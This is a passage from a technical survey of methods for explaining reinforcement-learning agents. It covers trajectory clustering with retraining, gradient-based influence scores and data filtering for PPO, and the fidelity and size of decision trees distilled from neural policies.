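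A mean ignores the order of its vectors. If each token always produced the same output, a submarine that fires and then surfaces would get the same embedding as one that surfaces and then fires. The encoders avoid this to some extent because each output depends on the tokens before it. If the second step came first, its observation might produce (2.4, 0.6) instead of (3, 0). Even if the other five outputs stayed the same, the embedding would be (0.9, 2.1). The decision transformer also adds a learned vector for the time step to each token. How much the embedding reflects the order still depends on what the network learned.

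Late events also have little influence. If the submarine bursts in the last of 30 steps, the burst appears directly in at most three of the 90 output vectors, although a low return-to-go may indicate it earlier.

The formula with 3T vectors fits the decision transformer, except that the third token holds the return-to-go instead of the reward. But during training, only the output at the state token has a target, the next action, so two thirds of the vectors in the mean come from positions whose final outputs have no target.

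The formula doesn't fit the trajectory transformer without changes. According to Hugging Face's Korean documentation page for the model, *궤적 트랜스포머*, the standard HalfCheetah version has 25 tokens per step: 17 for the observation, six for the action, and one each for the reward and the return-to-go. If the formula averages the vectors for all 25 tokens, 68% of them come from the observation and 4% from the reward, instead of a third from each. Clusters would then probably depend more on the robot's posture than on its reward.

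Pooling can also use learned weights. *Policy-Based Trajectory Clustering in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that one continuous stretch of a trajectory usually carries most of the information about which strategy produced it. Its encoder therefore computes a vector for the trajectory up to each step and takes a weighted sum of these vectors. The decoder predicts the action from this embedding and the current observation. Because the decoder already has the observation, the embedding can specialise in how the agent chooses its actions. Training an encoder to predict states as well encourages it to record where the agent was, so it might separate two runs that show the same behaviour in different places.

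### Why the pieces are 25 or 30 steps long

The 30-step Seaquest pieces come from 717 trajectories, and the 25-step HalfCheetah pieces from 1,000. Deshmukh and colleagues chose these lengths to suit the transformers' input sizes and to get good clusters. The Seaquest length matches the input size of Chen and colleagues' model for the game, which takes exactly 30 steps at a time. At the usual four frames per step, that is about two seconds of play. A plan that takes a minute can't fit in one piece, so the method can't identify it as a cause.

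The standard model takes 249 tokens at a time, or about ten HalfCheetah steps, but each HalfCheetah piece is 25 steps long, which is 625 tokens. Deshmukh and colleagues don't explain how they fitted these pieces into the model.

*TREX* overlaps neighbouring 20-step pieces by five steps. This makes a cut less likely to split a behaviour, but it also means that removing a cluster may not remove all of its experience from the training data. If a piece's two neighbours belong to other clusters, they still contain its first and last five steps, so half of the piece can remain.

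### What retraining can and cannot correct

Suppose again that ten trajectories taught the agent to use a corridor. If the encoder places all ten in one cluster, removing that cluster may change the decision. If it splits them evenly between two clusters, the agent can still learn the corridor from the five that remain, so removing either cluster leaves the decision unchanged. The method can therefore miss the trajectories responsible for a decision because of how the encoder grouped them.

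One defense of the method is that the encoder only proposes groups of trajectories, which retraining then tests. This is right up to a point, because retraining would measure what happens without a group even if the group were random. A poor encoder would mostly make the method miss causes or name groups that are too large, and would seldom make a harmless group look important.

But in Deshmukh and colleagues' method, the encoder also helps to choose among the groups after retraining, because the method breaks ties by the smallest data distance, which depends on the embeddings. Their Seaquest results suggest that this matters a great deal. They explained two agents that had learned from the same data with different algorithms, using the same clusters for both:

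| Cluster | Data distance | Share of decisions, main agent | Share of decisions, second agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.20 | 31% | 32% |
| 7 | 0.31 | 26% | 24% |
| 0 | 0.48 | 11% | 10% |
| 4 | 0.55 | 10% | 10% |
| 6 | 0.70 | 10% | 12% |
| 3 | 0.90 | 3% | 8% |
| 1 | 0.95 | 5% | 3% |
| 2 | 1.00 | 4% | 1% |

Deshmukh and colleagues take the similarity between the two agents as a sign that the method is reliable. However, the shares closely follow the data distance, which is the same for both agents because it depends only on the encoder and the data. The tie-breaking rule could therefore produce this similarity even if the agents had learned from different experience. The published tables also give the same proportion of changed actions for both agents, to four decimal places, in all eight clusters. Separately trained agents are very unlikely to match this exactly, so one column may be a copying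 error.

The rule can attribute few decisions to a cluster that strongly affects the agent. After cluster 3 was removed, the main agent's estimated return from the starting state fell from 86.0 to 3.0, by far the largest drop, and its actions changed more often than after any other removal. Yet the method attributed only 3% of decisions to cluster 3. Removing cluster 5, which received the largest share of decisions, slightly raised the estimated return.

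*TREX* avoids this problem because it doesn't use a data distance. Its encoder is also the expert's transformer, so the clusters reflect distinctions the agent makes. The disadvantage is that two behaviours the expert encodes similarly will probably end up in the same cluster.

Retraining doesn't test the description of a cluster either. In *TREX*, Rajapakse and colleagues describe each cluster by watching the pieces closest to its centre. They choose the number of clusters by the silhouette score, which for each piece is

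(b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is its average distance to the rest of its own cluster and b is its average distance to the nearest other cluster. A piece with a = 1 and b = 4 scores 0.75. A high average means that the clusters are well separated in the embedding space, but each may still contain several behaviours. Rajapakse and colleagues found an example in the cluster where the four-legged robot stands still: its embeddings form at least two separate clumps. Retraining showed that the cluster as a whole had almost no effect, but some of its pieces may show the robot doing something else.

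### Replacing the encoder and the clustering algorithm

In their replication, Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested whether the explanations depend on the encoder. They replaced the grid-world LSTM with a trajectory transformer and with BERT, a transformer developed for text, and found no notable difference in the results.

This is reassuring for the grid-world. BERT reads a sequence in both directions while the other encoders can't look ahead, but that difference doesn't seem to matter there. However, the board has only 49 cells, and a run that ends in lava is easy to tell from one that reaches a goal. In Seaquest, the encoder has to summarise 30 screen images, so two encoders could much more easily produce different results. Rajapakse and colleagues, who worked with simulated robots, list as a limitation that *TREX* is "sensitive to the choice of trajectory encoding and clustering".

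Deshmukh and colleagues also say that transformer embeddings should represent trajectories better than the raw lists of states and rewards that earlier researchers clustered. They base this on the success of transformers elsewhere and do not compare the two representations. If raw lists gave the same attributions, the method could do without the second opaque network.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also replaced X-means with DBSCAN, which groups points in dense regions and labels isolated points as noise. X-means assigns every trajectory to a cluster, so each one is left out of the data in one of the retrainings. With DBSCAN, an unusual trajectory may belong to no cluster. Unless the researchers treat the noise as a separate group, the method will never test that trajectory, so it can't appear in an explanation. In a separate replication, *Reproducibility Study of "Explaining RL Decisions with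 Trajectories"*, Feng, Bot and colleagues (2024) also tried alternative clustering and concluded that the method still worked.

The meanings of the clusters were harder to reproduce. Abdel Sadek and colleagues recovered only one of the three Seaquest behaviours that Deshmukh and colleagues described. The original code covered only the grid-world, so they had to rebuild the Seaquest experiment, and a difference in their version may explain the mismatch. But a user who applies the method to a new game would face the same choices of encoder, piece length and clustering, and would have no published list of behaviours to check the result against.

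### Dividing the runs into behaviours first

Rishav and colleagues give the encoder a larger role, since its output also determines the boundaries between behaviours.

Their encoder is part of a vector-quantized variational autoencoder (VQ-VAE), a network that compresses its input into a limited set of codes. A transformer takes up to 50 or 60 steps of states and actions, without the rewards, and produces a vector z for each moment. The network then replaces z with the nearest code in a learned codebook. If z is (1.8, 1.5) and the codebook contains (0, 1) and (2, 2), the squared distances are 3.49 and 0.29, so the network replaces z with (2, 2). A decoder predicts the following states from the codes. Training reduces the prediction error and pulls the encoder's vectors and the codes closer together. The codebook has 16 codes for the grid-world and 128 for Seaquest and HalfCheetah.

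Because z also depends on earlier steps, the same behaviour can receive different codes at different times. Rishav and colleagues therefore join the codes into a graph. The published strength of the link from code i to code j is

wᵢⱼ = frequency of moves from i to j + λ × (distance between i and j)²

They add the links in both directions and use spectral clustering to look for groups with strong links within them and weak links between them. They choose the number of groups from the largest gap between successive eigenvalues of a matrix that describes the graph.

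As printed, the formula gives a stronger link to codes that are further apart, although the stated aim is to group codes that are close together. The sign may be wrong, or the program may convert distance into similarity in a step that the paper omits. Rishav and colleagues set the constant λ to 0.4 for the grid-world, 0.6 for Seaquest and 0.7 for HalfCheetah, looking for values that produced groups people could interpret. The groups therefore make sense to people partly because λ was chosen for that purpose.

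For continuous actions, the method picks the imitation model whose prediction has the lowest mean squared error relative to the agent's action. Suppose the agent applies torques of 0.9 and −0.8. A "leaping" model predicts 0.7 and −0.6, for an error of 0.04, and a "braking" model predicts 0.1 and 0.2, for an error of 0.82, so the method attributes the action to leaping. For discrete actions, it compares the probabilities that the agent and each model give to every action.

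The method found ten behaviours in HalfCheetah and ten in Seaquest, as well as the 12 in the grid-world. The HalfCheetah groups include preparing to jump with the hind legs, braking, and recovering from a fall. The Seaquest groups include filling up with oxygen and being killed, which correspond to two of the three behaviours that Deshmukh and colleagues described. Two different encoders separated these behaviours, which is some evidence that they are really present in Seaquest data. Other groups are vaguer. Three Seaquest groups have the same label, "exploration variety", and Rishav and colleagues had trouble confirming by eye what one of the grid-world groups meant.

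The paper reports that the attributions were highly accurate but supports this only with examples, not numbers. It is also unclear what would count as an accurate attribution, because the experiments did not remove any behaviour and retrain. If the encoder misplaces a boundary, the imitation models learn from the wrong segments, and no later step can reveal the mistake.

The two methods could be combined by using these behaviours as the groups to remove. That would take 32 retrainings for the three tasks, compared with 28 for Deshmukh and colleagues' clusters.

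## The case for scoring training records by their gradients

Deshmukh and colleagues' method needs a sequence encoder and a new training run for every cluster of trajectories. It also needs a fixed dataset, which an agent that learns online doesn't have.

The alternative is to calculate influence from the training run itself. A neural network learns through small changes to its weights, and each training record contributes a gradient, the direction in which that record pushes the weights. If the push also makes a certain action more likely, the record supports that action. Comparing two gradients takes a multiplication, so the agent doesn't have to be retrained. This method scores every step rather than a cluster of trajectories, and it needs no encoder because the gradients come from the agent's own network. A developer can also use it while the agent is still learning.

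### How PPO uses its records

In *A Snapshot of Influence*, Hu, Wu and colleagues apply this idea to PPO, which works in rounds. In each round, the current policy acts until it fills a rollout buffer, a temporary store of records. The algorithm then updates the policy many times on these records, discards them, and starts the next round with the new policy. Each record holds a state, an action, a reward, the probability that the policy gave the action, and an estimate of the action's advantage. In most of these experiments, the buffer held 2,048 records, and the algorithm went through them ten times in batches of 64, for 320 updates per round.

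Using the same records so often is risky because they describe how the policy behaved at the start of the round. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, therefore limited how far a record can push the policy. For each record, PPO tries to increase

min( ratio × Â, clip(ratio, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × Â )

where Â is the advantage estimate, the ratio is the action's new probability divided by its old one, and the clip function keeps the ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. A typical ε is 0.2.

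Suppose a record has an advantage estimate of 2 and an old probability of 0.5. When the probability reaches 0.6, the ratio is 1.2 and the objective is 2.4. At 0.7 the ratio would be 1.4, but the clipped term would still be 2.4, so the record's gradient would be zero. If other records lower the probability to 0.3, the unclipped term is smaller, and the record's gradient pushes the probability back up.

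On seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that random play gets 0 and the best result gets 1, PPO averaged 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 with no limit. Schulman and colleagues also tried penalizing the KL divergence, a measure of how far the new action probabilities have moved from the old ones, but this variant scored at most 0.74.

### From a gradient step to an influence score

Hu and colleagues adapted TracIn, a score that Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020) developed for ordinary classifiers in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*. TracIn starts with the loss on one test example, which is high when the model gets that example wrong. Each time training uses a given training example, the test loss changes a little, and the training example's influence is the net reduction over all those times. If each update uses one example, the influences of all the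 training examples add up to the total fall in the test loss.

Measuring the test loss after every update would be slow, so TracIn estimates the changes. For a small change Δw in the weights, the loss changes by roughly its gradient times Δw. Gradient descent on a training example z makes the change Δw = −η∇ℓ(z), where η is the learning rate, ℓ is the loss and ∇ stands for the gradient. The loss on the test example z′ therefore falls by about

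η ∇ℓ(z′) · ∇ℓ(z)

TracIn adds this up over every update that used z. If an update uses a batch of b examples, each example gets 1/b of the product of its gradient and that of z′. A positive score means the training example reduced the test loss.

In reinforcement learning, a target function f, which should be high, replaces the test loss, and training maximizes PPO's objective instead of minimizing a loss. Both signs flip, so a positive score still means that the record helped.

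A policy with two parameters shows how this works. Suppose the agent can only move right or down. The first parameter counts in cells with lava below, the second in cells with the goal to the right, and the probability of moving right is the logistic function of the parameters that count. Both start at 0, so every probability is 0.5. The target is the logarithm of the probability of moving right in cell A, which has lava below and the goal to its right. Its gradient is (0.5, 0.5). Now consider two records from other cells:

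- In a cell with lava below, the agent moved down, and the advantage estimate is −2. The record's gradient is (1, 0), and its product with the target's gradient is 0.5.
- In a cell with the goal to the right, the agent moved right, but the advantage estimate is wrongly −2. The record's gradient is (0, −1), and the product is −0.5.

With a learning rate of 0.1, the scores predict that the target will rise by 0.05 after an update on the first record and fall by 0.05 after one on the second. The actual changes are 0.049 and −0.051. The first record helped the agent learn to move right in A, although it comes from a different action in a different cell. The second did harm because its advantage estimate was wrong.

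Garima and colleagues argue that this kind of score is better than deletion when the data contain near copies. In the corridor example, TracIn would credit each of the ten trajectories for its own updates. On a network that classifies handwritten digits, the estimated and actual changes in loss at each update had a correlation of 0.978. In another test, they mislabelled 10% of a set of photographs and ranked all the training images by each one's influence on its own loss. More than 80% of the wrong labels were in the top fifth of TracIn's ranking, compared with less than 50% for two rival methods.

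Practical versions are less exact. Most compute gradients only at a few saved checkpoints of the network, which may make the estimates less accurate, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes. The original derivation also assumes plain gradient descent on one example at a time, which *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) calls unrealistic. Many agents learn with Adam, an optimiser that rescales the step for each weight. Hu and colleagues calculate their scores as if training used plain gradient descent, even when it used Adam.

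### Scoring one round at a time

TracIn leaves out a record's effect on the data that an online agent collects later, and Hu and colleagues warn that the resulting errors may grow exponentially over many rounds. They therefore limit the question to one round. Once the agent has filled a buffer, its contents stay fixed until the round ends, so the round resembles a small offline problem. The score of a record is

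score = Σ ∇f · ∇(PPO objective for the record)

summed over the updates in that round that used the record.

The choice of f determines what the scores measure. To explain a decision, Hu and colleagues use the action target, log π(a | s), the logarithm of the probability that the policy π gives action a in state s. To find which records help the agent learn, they use the return target, the average of Â × log π(a | s) over a set of reference records. It rises when good actions become more likely and bad ones less likely. The actual return would be noisier, and it would have no fixed set of test cases because each policy visits different states.

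The method uses the buffer itself as its reference records, which avoids collecting more data but makes the method partly circular. At the start of a round, the gradient of the return target is the average of the gradients of all the records in the buffer. A record's score then measures how far its gradient points in the same direction as that average, and a "harmful" record is one whose gradient points against it. This works if the errors in the advantage estimates mostly cancel out, which Hu and colleagues argue they do as long as PPO is making progress. The scores became unreliable in one round of a highway-driving task, when PPO's performance was getting worse.

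### Harmful records and the growth of a behaviour

The records with the worst scores for the return target had wrong advantage estimates. In one grid-world, for example, some of them showed the agent turning away from the goal and getting a positive estimate for it. To check this, Hu and colleagues calculated better estimates on a small FrozenLake map by averaging the returns that followed each state and action. In many of the harmful records, the original estimate had the opposite sign and was far from the better one. Such a record trains the agent to repeat a mistake or avoid a good move. This diagnosis is useful because it points to a problem in how the algorithm estimates advantages, and not only in the data.

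The action target gave a different kind of result. Hu and colleagues followed one decision in the highway task, slowing down when close behind another car, and looked at which records supported it most as training went on. They found three phases:

1. Early in training, the top records showed the agent slowing down with a positive advantage estimate, or doing something else with a negative one. The traffic situation hardly mattered.
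2. Later, the top records came mainly from situations like the one in question, with a car close ahead.
3. Near the end of training, most scores were close to zero, and the top records showed no clear pattern in their states.

To measure the change, they gave each pair of records i and j a weight wᵢⱼ for how similar the fully trained network considers them, and calculated

roughness = Σ wᵢⱼ (Iᵢ − Iⱼ)² / Σ wᵢⱼ

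where Iᵢ is the rescaled score of record i. Roughness is low when similar records have similar scores. It was high in the first phase, fell sharply in the second and stayed low in the third. The same three phases appeared in Acrobot, a task in which the agent swings up a two-part arm.

Of the results with gradient scores, this one comes closest to explaining a decision. It also shows a weakness of looking at only one round. People usually want to explain a finished agent, but by the end of training the latest buffer has almost no influence on the decision. The agent learned the decision from records in earlier buffers, so the user would have to save those buffers and know which rounds to examine.

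### Filtering out the harmful records

Most of the experiments use the scores to improve training. As a first check, Hu and colleagues took individual rounds, removed every record with a negative score for the return target, and retrained from the start of each round. The new policy usually earned a higher return than the original. Removing the same number of records at random usually made the policy worse.

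The full algorithm, Iterative Influence-Based Filtering (IIF), does this in every round before the update. It computes each score only once, at the start of the round, so scoring takes 0.1 to 0.25 seconds, compared with 2 to 5 seconds for a standard PPO update. On six tasks, IIF matched the best performance of standard PPO in 20% to 67% fewer rounds.

These figures slightly overstate the method's benefit, because Hu and colleagues chose the share of negative records to discard separately for each task and reported the best setting. The best share was half on three simple tasks and 6.25% on BipedalWalker, a two-legged walking robot. Discarding all the negative records could lose much of the benefit. On LunarLander, IIF reduced the number of rounds by an average of 28% when it dropped an eighth of the negative records and 9% when it dropped them all. One likely reason is that influences don't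 simply add up, so a record that looks harmful in the full buffer may be useful once others are gone.

Since wrong advantage estimates were the common fault, a simpler filter might just discard records with wrong estimates. On FrozenLake, discarding records whose estimate had the wrong sign worked about as well as IIF. On a larger grid-world, this filter did worse than no filtering, probably because the agent rarely repeated the same action in the same state, which left too few cases to average.

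### Following a record over several rounds

A score from a single round can misrepresent a record's long-term value. *RL-IF* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), which shares four authors with IIF, describes two records from LunarLander that helped to steady the spacecraft. Both looked harmful within their own round, but their effects over more rounds were beneficial. Single-round scores also tended to overrate records from late in an episode.

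Liu and colleagues start from a leave-one-out effect: remove one use of a record from one batch, let training continue, and compare the target at the end. They estimate this without retraining by tracking Δ, the difference that the removal makes to the network's weights. At first, Δ is the step that the record would have caused, with its sign reversed:

Δ = (η / b) ∇ℓ(record)

where ℓ is now the PPO loss, the negative of PPO's objective. Every later update then changes Δ:

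new Δ = (I − (η / b) H) Δ + B Δ₀

Here I is the identity matrix, H contains the second derivatives of the loss, summed over the batch, and Δ₀ is the difference in weights at the start of the current round. The final score is the gradient of the target at the end of training times the final Δ.

The part with H is the optimisation effect. With slightly different weights, the next gradient is slightly different, so later training can shrink or enlarge the original difference. The part with B is the sampling effect, which applies from the next round onwards because a policy with different weights collects different data. For example, if the difference makes the policy 5% more likely to collect a record, that record's gradient counts 5% more.

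The optimisation effect alone can turn a harmful record into a useful one. Suppose removing a record shifts two weights by 0.3 and −0.2, and the return target rises by 1 for each unit of either weight. At first, the removal raises the target by 0.1, so the record looks harmful. If each later update halves the first shift and reduces the second by a tenth, the shifts after two updates are 0.075 and −0.162. The removal now lowers the target by 0.087, so the record was useful.

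Tracking a separate Δ for every record would take too long. Liu and colleagues start from the gradient of the target at the end of training and work backwards through the saved updates, scoring all the records in one pass. They also prove that, under certain conditions, including a shrinking learning rate, the sampling effect stays small relative to the optimisation effect. Their practical version omits the sampling effect. In retraining tests, this made almost no difference on two simulated robots, but it did make a difference on FrozenLake.

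The formula works for any smooth target, so it could also trace a single action to the training records behind it. The experiments use only the return target, with its sign reversed so that a negative score again marks a harmful record.

### What the longer view adds to filtering

RINSE, the filtering method that Liu and colleagues built on these scores, uses PPO with the KL penalty because clipping changes the gradient abruptly, which their approximation handles poorly. It first trains normally for up to five rounds, stopping early if the return falls. It then scores all the records from those rounds and discards a set share of the harmful ones. Finally, it goes back to the policy it had before those rounds and retrains on the remaining records, without collecting new experience.

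The table compares RINSE with IIF on six tasks. Each number is the percentage of standard PPO's data or running time that the method needed to reach the same performance:

| Task | Data, IIF | Data, RINSE | Time, IIF | Time, RINSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 86.3 | 74.9 | 110.2 | 103.0 |
| HalfCheetah | 57.7 | 45.4 | 75.0 | 63.9 |
| LunarLander | 52.6 | 49.8 | 76.1 | 89.9 |
| BipedalWalker | 74.8 | 47.1 | 94.9 | 67.9 |
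| Hopper | 72.2 | 63.9 | 94.5 | 88.9 |
| FrozenLake | 64.2 | 53.5 | 133.4 | 116.3 |

Liu and colleagues report an average saving of 42.8% of rollouts, close to the 44% that the table implies. The saving in time is smaller because scoring and retraining add 62% to 128% to the time each round takes. On Ant, a four-legged robot, and on FrozenLake, RINSE took longer than standard PPO. RINSE is therefore most attractive where experience is harder to obtain than computation, as with a physical robot.

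RINSE also reached higher returns. On Ant, its best average return was 1,643, against 862 for IIF and 734 for standard PPO, although its three runs differed widely. Liu and colleagues chose the share of records to discard by what worked best for IIF, so the comparison is fair to IIF. However, the standard agents were not very strong. On LunarLander, standard PPO reached only 99, while the PPO network that Marton and colleagues trained scored 241. Filtering may help less when the original training already works well.

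### Replay buffers and estimates of a policy's value

Many agents that learn online store their experience in a replay buffer and reuse it throughout training, so an early step can still affect a late update. For these agents, Hiraoka and colleagues estimate influence with random masks instead of gradients. In agents that had learned poorly, they used the estimates to find the steps that lowered the return, then removed the influence of those steps. They report significant improvements.

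They also found that, as training went on, the oldest steps increasingly affected how well the Q-function fitted those same steps. This suggests that the Q-function overfits to early experience. The policy showed no such clear trend. Like the return target, these measurements concern how well the agent learns or performs, not why it chose a particular action.

In *Interpretable Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning by Highlighting Influential Transitions*, Gottesman, Futoma and colleagues (2020) trace the estimate of how good a policy is to the data behind it. In off-policy evaluation, researchers estimate the value of a new policy from records that a different policy produced. A hospital might do this with past treatment records, since it can't test a new treatment policy on patients. Gottesman and colleagues ask how much the estimate would change without a particular transition,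 a single step from one state to the next.

For some kinds of estimate, they calculate the answer exactly, with no retraining and no gradient approximation. In one kind, the value of a state and action is the average over similar transitions in the data, each of which contributes its reward plus the discounted value of what came next. If a transition contributes y to an average q over N transitions, removing it changes the average by

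(q − y) / (N − 1)

The average of the contributions 2, 2, 2 and 10 is 4. Removing the 10 changes the average by (4 − 10) / 3 = −2, so it falls to 2. A second term in the full formula carries such changes back to the earlier states whose values depend on this state.

Clinicians review any transition that changes the estimate by more than a set threshold and judge whether it is typical. If there are none, the evaluation passes this check. When a transition looks like an error, the researchers can remove it and recalculate, restrict the estimate to patients it doesn't affect, or reject the evaluation. Sometimes an influential transition leads to a state where no similar patient in the data received the treatment that the new policy would choose. The data then can't support an estimate for that policy, and the researchers can detect this without an expert.

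When a rare sequence of transitions leads to a high reward, removing any one transition has the same effect as removing the whole sequence, so the method can save the experts' time by showing them only one. Gottesman and colleagues tried the method on a cancer simulator and, with practising clinicians, on intensive-care records of patients with dangerously low blood pressure.

### Language models

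Developers also use PPO to train language models, where the natural record is a prompt with the model's whole response, because the main reward comes only after the last word. Hu and colleagues and Liu and colleagues tested their filters on GPT-Neo, a 2021 model with 2.7 billion parameters, which is very small by 2026 standards. The model learned to continue provocative prompts without toxic language. One classifier supplied the reward during training, and a different one measured toxicity on separate prompts, which makes it less likely that the model merely learned to exploit the first classifier.

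Hu and colleagues had to change the return target to suit whole responses. With the original target, filtering sped up learning at first, but the model ended up no better than with standard PPO. With the new target, IIF discarded about half of the responses, which cut the time per round from 88 to 45 seconds. Training also took about half as many rounds, making it roughly four times faster overall, and the model reached a higher reward.

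In Liu and colleagues' version of the experiment, RINSE reached standard training's lowest toxicity more than three times faster than standard training did and more than twice as fast as IIF. IIF's advantage over standard training was much smaller than in the original experiment. This may be because both filters now had a discard setting of 10%, so IIF saved little time on each update. Liu and colleagues also checked that RINSE had not reduced toxicity by making the text worse. At the same level of toxicity, its responses were more varied than standard training's and, as measured by a separate language model, more predictable, which is a common sign of fluency.

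Other groups have proposed similar methods for language models. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (Rege, 2026) compares three of them. I-PPO scores and filters whole responses in a recent buffer. CROPI, which is for tasks whose answers a program can check, estimates influence from stored responses so that the model doesn't have to generate new ones. RFT-Inf estimates how the final training reward would change without a given training sample. As Rege points out, such methods differ in what they score, what they assume about later data and which result they measure, so their scores are not interchangeable.

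All these methods are mainly ways to choose training data. To find out why a model gives a certain answer, a developer needs a target for that answer, as in the highway experiment and in Nautiyal's test with a planted behaviour, where the results were mixed.

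## Whether a tree can be both small enough to read and true to the network

Gradient scores show which records shaped a policy, but not what the policy does. A decision tree is one of the most readable ways to describe that. Researchers who extract trees from networks report that the trees lose little. Bastani and colleagues, for example, extracted trees that got perfect scores in Pong and on cart-pole. Critics reply that a tree that loses little is too large to read. Much of this disagreement comes from different ideas of what the tree has to preserve.

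### Equal return, equal actions and equal reasons

A tree can match a network in return, in actions or in reasons. It matches in return if it gets as much total reward, in actions if it makes the same choice in each state (which is what fidelity measures), and in reasons if its choices depend on the same features in the same way. Two policies with the same reasons will act alike, and two that always act alike will get the same return. But policies can get the same return through different actions, or take the same actions for different reasons.

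On an empty seven-by-seven board with the start at the bottom left and the goal at the top right, policy A moves right until the last column and then goes up. Policy B moves up until the top row and then goes right. Both reach the goal in 12 moves, so their returns are equal. But they choose the same action only in the top row and the last column, which contain 12 of the 48 cells outside the goal, so B's fidelity to A is 25%. It is 50% over just the cells that A passes through. A fidelity score means little unless the reader knows which states it covers.

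The rule-extraction method *ORCAID* (2026) measures fidelity for continuous actions as the mean squared error between the surrogate's action and the network's, and reports it separately from reward and size. Separating fidelity from reward matters because a surrogate can outperform its network. In the Ms. Pac-Man experiments of *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025), a tree outperformed the PPO network it imitated. Unless this was luck, the tree acted differently from the network in states that affect the score, so it is a worse explanation of the network even though it plays better.

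A simple model can also have high fidelity to a network and still miss what makes the network good. *Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) studied networks that predict a number rather than choose actions. Some simple surrogates closely matched a network's outputs but predicted the real data less well than a linear model trained directly on the data. In reinforcement learning, a tree could agree with its network in 99% of states but choose the wrong action in the critical ones.

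A tree's reasons are the hardest to compare with the network's, because nobody can read the network's reasons. An experiment in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* avoids this problem by using a human expert's rule for fertilising maize in a crop simulator as the oracle. The rule follows the calendar, with doses of 27, 35 and 54 units at 39, 45 and 80 days after planting. The extracted program chose the same action as the rule every time, but it did so by comparing a nitrogen reading with the number of days since planting, the weight of the grain and the plant's biomass.

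The researchers note that these features fit agronomic principles, and a crop expert agreed, but the original rule doesn't use grain weight or biomass. These measurements probably worked as substitutes for the date because the simulated maize grew on a fairly regular schedule. If a crop grew unusually slowly, the program might fertilise on different days from the rule. This kind of mismatch would be much harder to notice if the oracle were a neural network.

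### How many nodes it takes to match every action

The largest tree that Bastani and colleagues report, for HalfCheetah, has 9,757 nodes. It earned a return of 4,014, which is 96% of the network's 4,189. Its 4,879 leaves, printed one per line, would fill about a hundred pages.

The percentage of its network's return that a tree keeps depends a lot on the network. The 1,024-leaf tree that Ringer and Tokic fitted for the same robot kept only 56%. But its network was much stronger, and the tree's return of 5,023 was higher than that of either the larger tree or the larger tree's network.

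On easier tasks, many of the leaves may be unnecessary. Ringer and Tokic's cart-pole tree grew far larger than the task required when they allowed it to, and pruning later cut it to six leaves without hurting performance. Vos and Verwer used a task in which a robot crosses a 5×5×5 block of cells, each with its own chance of making the robot disappear. A tree that exactly copied an optimal policy needed 68 decision nodes, while a tree optimised for return performed equally well with seven.

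In *dtControl2+ε*, Kinská, Křetínský and colleagues (2026) measured this trade-off on more tasks. Their tool requires an exact model of the task and a tolerance, ε. It returns a tree whose result, such as the probability of reaching a goal, is within ε of the best possible. To keep the tree small, the tool first drops states in which the choice doesn't matter, including those the agent never reaches, those in which every action is equally good, and those from which even the worst behaviour would worsen the result by less than ε. It then grows a tree, prunes it, and uses a model checker to confirm that the result is still within the tolerance.

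In their example, a robot on a hillside has to reach a repair site without hitting obstacles, and each move has a 10% chance of ending in a slide to the south. The size of the tree depends on what it has to preserve:

| What the tree preserves | Nodes |
|---|---|
| The computed policy's action in every state | 33 |
| The best possible chance of success | 21 |
| A chance of success within 0.001 of the best | 5 |

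The five-node tree is easy to put into words: go up to the top edge, then right to the far edge, then down. It is slightly worse than the best policy because a robot that keeps going up may slide back into an obstacle.

Kinská and colleagues count a tree of up to 15 nodes as small enough to explain. The trees for 15 of their 38 benchmarks met this limit with no tolerance, 28 with a tolerance of one millionth and 30 with a tolerance of 0.01. At 0.01, 18 of the trees had a single node. For a protocol that shares a resource among five processes, an exact copy of the policy took 171,373 nodes, but a single node was enough because every choice in every reachable state led to success.

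So on these benchmarks, most of the nodes in an exact copy record choices that hardly affect the result. This supports the extractors on return, but it also supports the critics, because the small trees describe a good way to do the task, which may not be how the original policy does it. One limitation is that the original policies came from an exact solver, not a neural network. Another is that a tolerance of 0.01 is strict only if success is likely to begin with. If the best possible chance of reaching the goal is 0.005, a tree that never reaches it is still within the tolerance.

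### Tracing one decision and simulating the whole policy

The INTERPRETER researchers object that VIPER's trees can be explained but not simulated. Anyone can list the tests that led to an action, they argue, but people can't do a deep tree's computations themselves. The computer scientist Zachary Lipton had distinguished between two meanings of simulatability, working out a single action by hand and reading through the entire model. The objection is too strong for the first meaning. VIPER's Pong tree has 769 nodes, and if it were balanced, a decision would take about nine comparisons, which a person can do in a minute. The objection is right for the second meaning, since few people could keep the tree's 385 leaves in mind.

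Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, measured both meanings without human participants. They distilled trained networks from a public collection into about 40,000 simpler policies: linear formulas, ordinary and oblique trees set at 4 to 128 nodes, and very small neural networks. They used the time a computer needs to choose one action as a proxy for the effort of working out that action by hand, and the program's size in bytes as a proxy for the effort of reading all of it.

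Before measuring, they "unfolded" each policy, rewriting it as plain Python that does one operation after another. Figures from the INTERPRETER paper suggest why this is necessary. Trees with 64 test nodes took 79 microseconds per action as Python programs and 236 as objects in a standard software library. A network in a different library took 466 microseconds, so comparing it with the trees partly measures the software.

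After unfolding, trees chose actions faster than neural networks. But when readability was measured by program size, a network could be more readable than a tree with a similar number of parameters. The best compromise between simplicity and reward was a small neural network on LunarLander and a tree on Pong. On LunarLander, policies could be simpler, up to a point, without earning less reward. On Pong, only fairly simple policies solved the game.

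The number of input features was the strongest predictor of how simple a task's good policies would be. In a model that Kohler and colleagues trained to predict this simplicity, it accounted for 81% of the predictive importance for computing time and 36% for program size. Some fairly simple policies solved Pong (20 features) and HalfCheetah (17), but none of the study's policies solved Seaquest (180). INTERPRETER's programs had matched or nearly matched their network's score on Seaquest, but a program can match a network without solving the game.

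Kohler and colleagues point out that their measures agree with user studies, for example in rating large trees as harder to read than small ones. But a computer compares two numbers equally fast whether or not a person knows what the numbers mean. Ringer and Tokic acknowledge a similar problem with counting leaves, since a larger tree with clear features may be easier to read than a smaller one with obscure features.

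### Trees need features with names

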